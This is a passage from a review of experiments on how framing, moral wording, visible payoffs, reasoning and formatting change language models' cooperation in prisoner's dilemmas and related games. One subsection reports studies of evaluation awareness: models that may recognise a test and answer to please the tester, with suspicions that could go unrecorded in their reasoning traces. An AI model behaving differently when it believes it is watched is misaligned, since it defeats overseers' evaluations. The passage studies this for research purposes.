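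This is weak evidence, however. Against the respectful rival, GPT-4o respected privacy in every month of three runs and in no month of the other seven, so a few runs with the opposite result would erase the gap. The prompt also includes a warning that if both companies violate privacy, watchdogs will notice and customers will leave. That gives a company whose rival already violates privacy a business reason to respect it, even though the payoffs already account for the lost customers.

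Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. Without the threat of bankruptcy, it respected privacy in every month against a rival that also did so, and in 25% of months against a rival that did not, as if privacy were a favour to the other company. Adding the bankruptcy rule cut its score against the respectful rival from 100% to 1.7%. The rule makes respecting privacy dangerous when the rival violates it, because a company that is alone in respecting privacy keeps only a quarter of the market, which is fewer than 20 users when the market has fewer than 80. This rival never violated anyone's privacy, so Claude never faced that danger.

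The threat of bankruptcy lowered the average score of all nine models. Like the harm to users, it changes what the player stands to lose, not just how the task is worded.

MoralSim's stories also contain moral wording. The options are called "privacy-violating" and "environmentally harmful", which are moral judgements as well as descriptions. One of the paraphrases that Backmann and colleagues used to check their results happens to make the judgement more explicit, by changing "privacy-respecting" data to "ethically sourced" data. Across all the paraphrases, scores changed by only 1.8 points on average. This is only weak evidence that moral words add little once the stakes are clear, because the check covered just GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in two configurations. In three of the four combinations, the score was already 100% or close to zero. Only GPT-4o's score in the privacy dilemma, at 75%,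 had much room to both rise and fall.

### Moral words with the payoffs unchanged

The best evidence on moral wording without any outside harm comes from two papers on how much small prompt changes affect simulations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in three ways. The canonical version names the game and calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moralized version never mentions the prisoner's dilemma and offers a choice between cooperating "fairly with the other person" and exploiting that person "for personal gain". The risk version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier but potentially higher reward".

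The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each version had 30 runs in which two copies of a model played each other, and 30 runs against each of four fixed programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random and one that played tit for tat. GPT-5.2 was the main model. Ye and colleagues concluded that moral wording increased cooperation, and that two copies playing each other also earned more.

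Their October paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives figures for each of four models and corrects for the number of comparisons, which the May paper doesn't. For two copies playing each other, Ye and colleagues report these changes from the canonical version, with cooperation in percentage points, payoffs in points per round and an asterisk for statistical significance:

| Model | Moral: cooperation | Moral: payoff | Risk: cooperation | Risk: payoff |
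|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3* | +0.42* | +4.7 | +0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.03 | +3.3* | +0.09* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −0.19 | −7.5 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2* | +0.03* | −6.7* | −0.12* |

Moral wording clearly made a large difference to one of the four models. (The 9-point maximum mentioned earlier for these three descriptions applies only to the other three models.) The effect on DeepSeek was statistically significant but tiny, and Gemini cooperated less, though that could be chance.

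Like the community story, the moralized version drops the name of the game, which may be a cue to defect. The risk version drops the name too, so it provides a rough check. GPT-5.2 cooperated 14.7 points less under the risk wording than under the moral wording, so the missing name probably doesn't explain most of the rise. The risk wording is inaccurate, however, which weakens the check. In any single round, defection is the safer choice, because a defector gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get 0.

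The baseline also seems inconsistent with another result in the same paper. If moral wording added 19.3 points, GPT-5.2 cooperated in at most 80.7% of rounds under the canonical wording. Yet in the paper's test of different character descriptions, it cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the same description used here. Either something else in the prompt differed between the two tests, or results vary a lot from one batch of 30 runs to the next. Either would make it harder to attribute a 19-point change to moral wording.

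The payoffs reveal a little more about what GPT-5.2 did. Two copies average 3 points each if both cooperate, 2.5 if one exploits the other, and 1 if both defect. If c is the cooperation rate and m the share of rounds in which only one of them cooperates, the average payoff is

1 + 2c + 0.5m

Cooperation rose by 0.193, which accounts for 0.39 of the 0.42-point rise in payoff. The remaining 0.03 implies that m, the rate at which one copy exploited the other, rose by about 6 percentage points. Mutual defection therefore fell by about 22 points, and mutual cooperation rose by about 16. If the model had come to find exploitation repugnant, we might have expected m to fall. However, there were more cooperators to exploit, so the chance that any one of them was exploited may have fallen.

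All three versions tell the model to maximise its points, and the character description tells it to look for "exploitable patterns" in the opponent's play. GPT-5.2 earned more when it cooperated more with its copy. The moral wording may therefore have helped it earn more points, as instructed, by making both copies expect cooperation, much as the name "Community Game" seems to do in people.

The program that always cooperates is a stricter test, because a model that cooperates with it gives up 2 points every round and gets nothing in return. But the October paper's main figure for fixed opponents is an average over all four programs and doesn't show whether cooperation rose or fell. Between the canonical and moral versions, cooperation changed by 11.7 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.5 for Gemini and 1.6 for DeepSeek. The wording affected Claude Haiku more against the programs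 than against its copy, while it affected GPT-5.2 and Gemini less. A 19-point effect between copies may therefore not carry over to other partners.

### A value or a hint

When moral wording raises cooperation, the model may be applying a value it holds, such as not taking advantage of people. It may also have inferred which answer is expected, which is easy to infer when the options are to "cooperate fairly" or to "exploit the other person for personal gain".

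The two readings are hard to tell apart partly because the points are worth nothing to the model. Capraro and Vanzo, who changed a single verb in a dictator game, paid people real money, so a participant who refused to "steal" earned 50 cents less. A model that gives up 50 imaginary cents loses something only to the extent that it has been instructed to earn as much as it can. MoralSim's prompts don't include this instruction, so a model gives up nothing by making the moral choice. The prompts used by Ye and colleagues do include it, so a model that cooperates with the program that always cooperates gives up points it was asked to earn.

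Capraro and Vanzo's single-verb design would suit models well, because neither a partner's expected move nor later rounds can explain a generous choice. They also reversed the order of the two options for half of the participants. The order didn't affect people's choices, but it sometimes affected GPT-4o's in Robinson and Burden's stories, so this control matters more for models. An experimenter could also ask the same model, in a separate conversation, how wrong it is to steal or not to give, instead of asking other people. If the model's generosity followed its ratings, its choices would agree with its moral judgements. That wouldn't show that it holds the value, because a model that is good at spotting the approved answer would give it both times.

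A more telling test would use moral language to favour the selfish act. The prompt could call defection "standing up for yourself" and cooperation "giving in to the other player", while stating the same payoffs. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of runs under neutral wording and 80% when cooperation is praised. If the rate drops to 40% when defection is praised, the model is following the praise. If it stays near 60% or above, the model is responding to the effects on the other player, which are the same under all three wordings. The payoffs need to be simple enough for the model to understand without help, because otherwise even a model with firm values might reasonably rely on the prompt's description of an act as wrong.

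Engel and colleagues' price-fixing game comes close to this test, because its wording condemned cooperation. But cooperation also hurt the customers in that story, so a model would have defected whether it cared about them or merely avoided whatever the prompt condemned.

An experimenter could separate the two by varying the harm and the moral wording independently. One prompt would mention that an option uses the text of users' private messages, without calling it a violation. Another would call an option "unethical" in a game where it harms nobody outside the game. A model that holds the value should react to the first prompt even without being told that anything is wrong, while a model that follows hints in the wording should react mainly to the second.

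An experiment can also vary the number of people harmed. If a model respects privacy in about half of its runs when a thousand users are affected, that rate has room to rise or fall when the number is changed to ten or a million. The moral words stay the same, as does the answer the prompt seems to favor, so a hint in the wording can't be the reason if the model's choices change with the number of users.

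## Abstract games and visible payoffs

A dilemma without users, a contract or moral labels has only its payoffs left. Four cues make a prompt look like a textbook exercise: the word "game", a table of payoffs, points as the currency, and options called "cooperate" and "defect". Most prompts contain several of these, so it is often hard to tell which one a model responds to.

The textbook answer depends on the number of rounds. In a single prisoner's dilemma, it is to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When the game repeats and nobody knows when it will end, the best-known answer is tit for tat, which begins by cooperating. When both players know which round is the last, both should defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A model that has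 learned these answers may therefore cooperate or defect in the first round, depending on the information in the prompt about later rounds.

### From a story to a payoff table

Cobben, Huang and colleagues built *GT-HarmBench* from an MIT catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 turned the entries into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, two psychiatrists at different hospitals each choose between explaining every risk of a drug trial to their patients and rushing them into signing. The stories describe how good each outcome is for each decision-maker without using numbers or game-theory terms.

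Each of the fifteen models advised both decision-makers in separate prompts. A pair of answers counted as a success only when both were cooperative, which is a stricter measure than the cooperation rate. A model that cooperated at random in 70% of its answers would score 49%.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoff table, with the options called Action A and Action B. Adding the published shifts to the story results gives these figures, in percent, with the story first and the bare table second:

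| Model | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 → 0 | 1 → 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 → 8 | 6 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 79 → 29 | 5 → 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 → 0 | 4 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 → 0 | 9 → 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 → 0 | 14 → 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 → 0 | 21 → 100 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 → 0 | 20 → 99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 → 0 | 27 → 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 → 0 | 40 → 100 |
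| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 → 0 | 53 → 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 → 0 | 51 → 99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 → not tested | 76 → not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 → 0 | 65 → 93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 → 0 | 91 → 100 |

Averaged over the 14 models that saw the bare tables, both answers were to defect in 91.2% of the 490 dilemmas.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest shift, at 98 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast the smallest, at 2. This apparent difference in sensitivity to framing is a floor effect. Twelve of the 14 models ended at zero, so the size of each one's shift equals its score in the stories.

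The bare table also leaves out the psychiatrist's patients, who appear in the story but not in the payoffs, which cover only the two doctors. A model that cooperated to protect the patients loses that reason when given only the table. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 98-point shift came from the change of frame and how much from the removal of moral stakes.

The bare tables did not make the models selfish in general. In snowdrift, where the worst outcome occurs when both players are aggressive, Grok reached the best joint outcome in 54% of the stories and 92% of the bare tables. In the stag hunt, where cooperation pays if the other player cooperates too, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 70% with stories to 90% with bare tables. Without a story, these models seem to take the dominant action if there is one and otherwise often choose what works well for both players.

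Llama 3.2 3B is an exception because it seems not to have used the payoffs. One of the six games has an option that is better for everyone in every case, and the model chose it for both players in 100% of the stories and 0% of the tables. When the players only had to match each other, it succeeded in every table. A model that always answered "Action B" would produce the table results if the better option usually comes first. The model's 100% defection rate is therefore poor evidence of strategic play.

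In a milder test, Cobben and colleagues kept the stories and added the payoff numbers. On average across the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often. Removing the stories lowered this average by about 22 points, so visible numbers alone could account for roughly half of that larger drop.

This average combines models that responded quite differently. Scores fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok's score rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept cooperating when the payoffs were shown and stopped only when the story was removed. The GPT-5 models cooperated less once they saw the payoffs, even though the story still involved patients or the public.

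### Points and the instruction to maximise them

In many experiments, a prompt that introduces points also tells the model to collect as many as possible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such prompts to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

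In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o consistently defected in all four games, usually 100% of the time. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned trust or the group's welfare. In *GT-HarmBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen to cooperate for both players in 75% of the stories.

These results are weak evidence about selfishness, because a model that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma is following the instruction to maximise its own points. The traveler's dilemma gives better evidence that the models follow textbook reasoning. The textbook answer is $2, because each player expects the other to undercut and to expect the same in return, so the amounts fall until neither can go lower. But $2 is the best choice only against someone who reasons in the same way. Against a player who names $5, naming $2 earns $4, while naming $4 earns $6.

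The same models cooperated much more when cooperating benefited them. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average payoff was 0.07 in single rounds, 0.59 when the players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that paid one player for cooperating with the other.

GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in single rounds, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. Its cooperation may have reflected random choice rather than generosity. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases in which it identified the dominant action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". On the bare tables, both of its answers were cooperative in 29% of cases and both were selfish in 30%, close to the 25% expected for each if it had chosen at random.

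None of this isolates the effect of points. A clean test would give the same instruction with the payoffs in points, dollars or litres of water.

### The word "game"

Some models still cooperate when the prompt calls the task a game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts told the models they were playing a game with another player. Payoffs were in points, and neutral letters such as J and F stood for the options. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the games that measure cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

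Claude Opus 4.6's top cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Excluding the first round, these rates imply about 71% cooperation against players who cooperate three quarters of the time and 34% against players who cooperate a third of the time. The larger models, including Opus 4.6, faced only fixed programs and played each combination once, while the smaller models also played each other. GPT-5 Nano's low rate reflects the model more than its opponents, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after the other player had cooperated.

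The tenth round is the closest to a single game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, where backward reasoning starts. Claude Opus 4.5 still cooperated in 56.3% of its final rounds, although it defected in almost all the bare tables in *GT-HarmBench*. Points and neutral letters therefore don't always lead it to defect. It may have been reciprocating after nine rounds with a cooperative partner. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they simply don't apply backward reasoning.

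Affonso describes the differences between developers as "strategic personalities", but some of the rankings reverse in the stories of *GT-HarmBench*. In the ten-round games, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%. In the story dilemmas, GPT-5 Mini cooperated for both players in 66% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 9%.

Repetition could also explain the difference, because one set of dilemmas was repeated and the other wasn't. Affonso planned versions with cover stories and different goals but did not run them at scale, so the ranking holds for only one way of presenting the games. The larger Claude models are more consistent, with high cooperation in both comparisons, but two of them defected in the bare tables.

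### Memorised games

Calling a game's options "cooperate" and "defect" can lead a model to answer a familiar game instead of the one in the prompt. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the two words and leaving the payoffs otherwise unchanged. In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate spend one year each in prison, and two who defect spend three each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other player serves five years. After the swap, "defect" means the action that helps the other player. A model that decides by the payoffs, whether generous or selfish, should therefore choose the opposite word.

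Ong tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, on the first move of a repeated game, with 20 runs per condition. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the model chose "defect", or the letter Y in its place, before and after the swap:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
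| Says only "a game" | 0 → 70 | 0 → 35 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 |
| Uses X and Y | 25 → 70 | 5 → 100 | 0 → 90 | 11 → 75 |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever reacted to the swap. Both explained that tit for tat starts by cooperating, and so chose the word "cooperate" even though it now stood for the selfish action.

The first two prompts differ only in their opening sentence, whereas *Corrupted by Reasoning* dropped much else along with the game's name in its retelling. Removing the name changed GPT-4o's answer in 70% of the runs without reasoning. This result is the clearest evidence that a textbook name can outweigh the payoffs in a model's answer. The prompt with X and Y is harder to interpret because it also replaced prison years with dollars and called the game a "competition".

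In one run, GPT-4o recognized the prisoner's dilemma without being told, but then mixed the new payoffs with the old ones. It correctly wrote that two defectors serve one year each, but also that a lone defector goes free, which was true only under the old payoffs. Ong thinks this mistake led the model to cooperate. But under the mixed payoffs, defecting would have been better for each player whatever the other did, and also better for both together, so the mistake can't explain why the model chose "cooperate". The appeal of the word "cooperate" or of the tit-for-tat rule seems a better explanation.

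These results are old for this field, and Ong tested no models built to reason at length. In the bare tables, the newer models defected in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly avoided conflict in snowdrift, although both games used the same two labels. This suggests that many of them do use the payoffs, but they may have recognised each game from the order of its payoffs and given the textbook answer.

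### Reasoning towards the textbook answer

Step-by-step reasoning can make a model more likely to find the argument for defection. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single public goods game with three other players. It could keep its endowment or contribute all of it to a pool, which was doubled and split equally. Without added reasoning steps, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. With five or six steps the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7%.

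GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In one trial, they were to clarify the objective, analyse the consequences of cooperating, analyse those of defecting, compare the two, and then "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Comparing its own payoff from each action is most of the dominance argument, and the last step is an instruction to act on that comparison. The steps don't include considering what happens if all four players reason this way.

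Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, again with 100 trials per game. The table gives the cooperation rate in the first two games and the share given away in the dictator game, all in percent:

| Without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
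| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but not every pair isolates the effect of reasoning. o1 and GPT-4o are different models with different training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model with an optional reasoning mode, and its cooperation rates fell by only 4 and 6 points. Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o, also without changing the model, cut contributions by 63 points. The effect of reasoning must therefore depend partly on what the model would otherwise have done and on what it reasons about.

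DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without a reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues later found the same tendency to defect in Qwen3-30B and in Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a newer model can give the answer a reasoning model would reach without working through the steps.

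Reasoning doesn't always lead to defection, either. The models in *GT-HarmBench* used a medium reasoning setting where one was available, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose cooperation for both players in 98% of the stories. In an analysis of written reasoning from four models, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the models missed the best joint outcome, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when they reached it. The analysis pools models that differ in both their arguments and their choices, so it doesn't show that the arguments caused the choices. A story gives a model more to reason about than a table does, and some models' reasoning uses that extra material to support cooperation.

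In Ong's experiment, the effect of reasoning also depended on the names of the options. After the swap, reasoning made GPT-4o less likely to follow the new payoffs when the options were "cooperate" and "defect" (35% with reasoning, 70% without), but more likely when they were X and Y (100% with, 70% without). With 20 runs per condition, the 35-point gap is only borderline significant. Still, reasoning could plausibly lead a model towards a memorised answer when the prompt contains the familiar words, and towards the actual payoffs when it doesn't.

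### Recognising a dilemma without following the textbook

Cobben and colleagues found evidence that recognising a prisoner's dilemma in a story is not enough to make a model defect, which is the textbook answer. When asked to classify the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each got about 91% right, but Sonnet cooperated for both players in 75% of the story dilemmas and Grok in 2%. Sonnet evidently knew the theory, since it referred to equilibria and dominant strategies more often than any of the other three models whose reasoning the researchers analysed.

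A model that can classify a game on request may not identify it unprompted, so some stories may have hidden the dilemma. But the more likely explanation for the results with bare tables is that the tables give a model nothing to weigh against its own payoff. A model that recognises the dilemma in the story can still take the patients into account, whereas in the table it can only collect points or give them up for a player it has no information about.

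A researcher could test this by keeping the table's numbers and neutral labels but adding one sentence about a third party who gains when both players choose Action A. If cooperation returned, the missing stakes would explain much of the defection. If it stayed near zero, the format would be the more likely cause.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a prompt as a test may choose what the tester seems to want. Cobben and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for such evaluation awareness in 2,666 reasoning traces (the text a model produces before its answer) from ten models. It flagged nine traces, or 0.34%, seven of which came from prisoner's dilemmas. No model had more than 2% of its traces flagged.

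This is reassuring about what the models wrote, but their traces may omit things that affected their answers. If models wrote down such a suspicion only once in every 50 times it influenced them, a rate of 0.34% in the traces would correspond to a true rate of 17%. The researchers have no independent measure of how often a suspicion influences a model without appearing in its trace.

The judge also looked for traces in which a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. Noting that the setting was artificial did not count on its own. In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins by calling a story "a classic coordination game scenario". The judge flagged none of the 45 coordination traces it read from that model. Recognising an exercise differs from suspecting an evaluation, but it could affect a model's choice in much the same way.

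For five of the ten models, the judge read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit passing remarks about being tested. Such omissions probably don't explain the low total, because the judge flagged a larger share of the summaries (0.42%) than of the full traces (0.27%). The ten models did not include Grok 4.1 Fast, so the check can't help explain why it cooperated so rarely.

The 0.34% figure also comes from stories written to resemble real decisions, so it can't be applied to bare payoff tables. A grid of numbers for Action A and Action B plainly looks like an exercise, and a model can treat it as one without suspecting a hidden evaluation. Even a perfect detector of such suspicions could therefore miss why the model answered as it did.

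## Separating the frame from everything else in the prompt

Suppose a model contributes 14 tokens to a "community project" and 9 to a "joint venture" when the payoffs are the same. The frame may explain the difference, but the two prompts probably also differ in the goal they suggest, whether the players seem likely to meet again, and details such as sentence structure. An experimenter can test these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

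### Goals

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, started with a very plain prisoner's dilemma. The model is "in an interaction with another agent" over several rounds, the options are L (cooperate) and R (defect), and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. They then added one sentence to the prompt, a different one in each version, and asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for their first move. This is how many times out of 50 each model cooperated:

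| Added sentence | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 50 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Play like a pro." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 49 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Maximize your points", while keeping the other's welfare in mind | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
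| "Think about winning." | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling the models to maximise their own points stopped three of them from ever cooperating on the first move. Adding a few words about the other player's welfare brought cooperation back to 100%. This is one of the largest framing effects in this literature.

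The sentence about fairness could hardly raise first-round cooperation, because four of the models already cooperated every time without it. Its effect is clearer in later rounds, for which Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. After both players had defected, GPT-4o never cooperated under the plain prompt and always cooperated when told to think about fair outcomes. After being exploited, Gemini gave 0 cooperative answers under the plain prompt and 48 with the fairness sentence.

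The system prompt was "Follow specified goals", so a model that changed its play when the researchers specified a goal was following an instruction. These effects may therefore be larger than they would be with an ordinary prompt.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o didn't follow "Maximize your own number of points" very well. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 in every round. After three rounds, the cooperator has 9 points and the defector has 7. If two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the way they answered, each would earn 3 points per round under the plain prompt but only 1 when told to maximize. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating and arguably followed the instruction better. For the other three, "maximize" may have worked partly as a cue to be selfish, much as a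 frame does.

A scenario that hints at a goal, such as Lorè and Heydari's scenario about friends seeking a compromise, may have the same effect. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving every frame the same explicit goal. Running one version with a selfish goal and another with a considerate one is worthwhile, because either goal alone could push cooperation to 0% or 100% and hide any effect of the frame.

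The comparison should also control for the effect of adding any sentence. "Play like a pro" sets no definite goal and barely affected the first move. But after Claude had exploited its partner, the sentence reduced Claude's cooperation from 50 times out of 50 to 5, and Llama's fell from 49 to 0. A goal sentence should therefore be compared with a sentence of similar length that sets no goal, and the word "pro" may be too competitive for a neutral sentence.

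### Future rounds and unstated payoffs

Pal and colleagues also ran a single-round version, which ended with the statement that there would be no further interaction with the other agent. In the repeated game, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini had each cooperated on 41 to 50 of their first moves. In the single-round version, Gemini cooperated in 8 of its 50 runs and the other three in none, while Llama still cooperated every time.

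The game changed, so this drop isn't a framing shift. As calculated earlier, a 50% chance of another round can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. When Pal and colleagues gave the repeated game a 50% chance of ending after each round, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated on every first move and GPT-5 on 49 of 50. A story about friends or neighbours could therefore raise cooperation a lot just by suggesting that the players will meet again.

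Every frame should state whether there will be another round. Claude and GPT-4o always defected in the single-round game, but in games of exactly ten rounds they cooperated even in the last, where the incentive is the same. They may have been rewarding nine rounds of cooperation. They may also have failed to infer that the tenth round was the last, because the prompt gave the length of the game and the current round but didn't say that no round would follow.

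Unstated payoffs, such as the reaction of a chief executive's shareholders, are harder to remove. One remedy is to state in every frame that the points include all consequences for everyone. Another is to measure how much the frame is worth in points.

Pal and colleagues used payoffs that would suit this. Two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get *x* each, a lone defector gets 10 + *x*, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets *x* fewer points by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, Gemini cooperated on all 50 first moves when *x* was 0, on 24 when it was 8, and on 5 when it was 9.

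An experimenter could vary how many points a model gives up by cooperating in a single-round game, and find the number at which it cooperates half the time under each frame. If that number is 3 for executives and 7 for friends, the friendly frame raises it by 4 points. If the friends' number drops from 7 to 4 once the prompt states that the points cover all consequences, and the executives' number stays at 3, then imagined consequences account for 3 of those 4 points. This method also works for models that always cooperate or always defect at the usual payoffs, provided that their choice changes at some number of points.

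### Formatting, order, language and units

In their May paper, Ye and colleagues distinguish between changing a simulation's content, such as its goals and future rounds, and changing how the prompt presents it, such as through bullet points, synonyms or the order of instructions. One might expect changes in presentation to matter less than a frame.

They can matter much more. In their October paper, Ye and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same character, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and described it in a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. The table below shows the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points, for the character's format and for the three descriptions of the game (canonical, moral and risk):

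| Model | Format of the character | Description of the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 |

The format mattered more than the frame for three of the four models, about 4 times as much for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and more than 20 times as much for Claude. If one frame comes with a bullet list and another with a paragraph, the gap between them could easily be due to the list.

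The labels and order of the options pose a similar problem. In Robinson and Burden's stories, swapping the letters of the two options changed about a fifth of GPT-4o's decisions. Pal and colleagues always listed L first and made it the cooperative option, so Llama's perfect cooperation in the single-round game could partly reflect a preference for the letter L or for the first option. Llama mostly chose R when told to exploit the other player, so such a preference can't fully explain its choices, but without a swapped version nobody can tell how much of its cooperation came from the label or the order.

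Even the units can change a model's choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports on 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of the same model. The researchers assembled the data in August and September 2026. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Averaged over five languages, each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales were:

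| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The highest of ten rates will always exceed the lowest, even if the scale has no effect. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and measured the range each time. Even Claude's 8-point range was larger than chance would normally produce (p = 0.0025).

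Grok cooperated in 88% of decisions when the factor was 10, 65% when it was 100, and 87% when it was 1,000, which doesn't look like a sensible response to higher stakes. A framing study could introduce this effect by accident, because a story about firms tends to involve millions of dollars and a story about neighbours a few tokens. Both frames should use the same numbers and, if the stories allow it, the same unit.

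Within each model, cooperation varied about twice as much across payoff scales in some languages as in others, and it varied most in English for four of the five models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts contained a contradictory goal, so the translations may explain these differences. A framing experiment should compare its frames within one language and then repeat the comparison in another.

Averaging over models can hide how much cooperation varies across the scales. Some models cooperated more at the scales where others cooperated less, so the average cooperation rate of the five models varied by only 15 points, while the rates of individual models varied by 25 points on average.

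### A robustness score

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a single number for how little a model's choices depend on the frame. For two frames in which the model chooses each action with probabilities *p* and *q*, they take the average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where Σ is a sum over the available actions:

D(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

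D is 0 when the probabilities are identical and log 2 when the model never chooses the same action under both frames. The robustness score for a game uses the two frames that differ most:

R = 1 − (largest D) / log 2

For example, GPT-4 in the 2023 prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 0% of runs as an executive and 98.7% as a friend. The average probabilities are 0.4935 for cooperating and 0.5065 for defecting. The executive's sum is log(1/0.5065) = 0.6802. The friend's sum is 0.987 × log(0.987/0.4935) + 0.013 × log(0.013/0.5065) = 0.6365. D is the mean of the two, 0.658. Dividing D by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.950, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of about 0.05.

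The same formula gives these scores for other pairs of cooperation rates:

| First frame | Second frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.99 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 0% | 98.7% | 0.05 |

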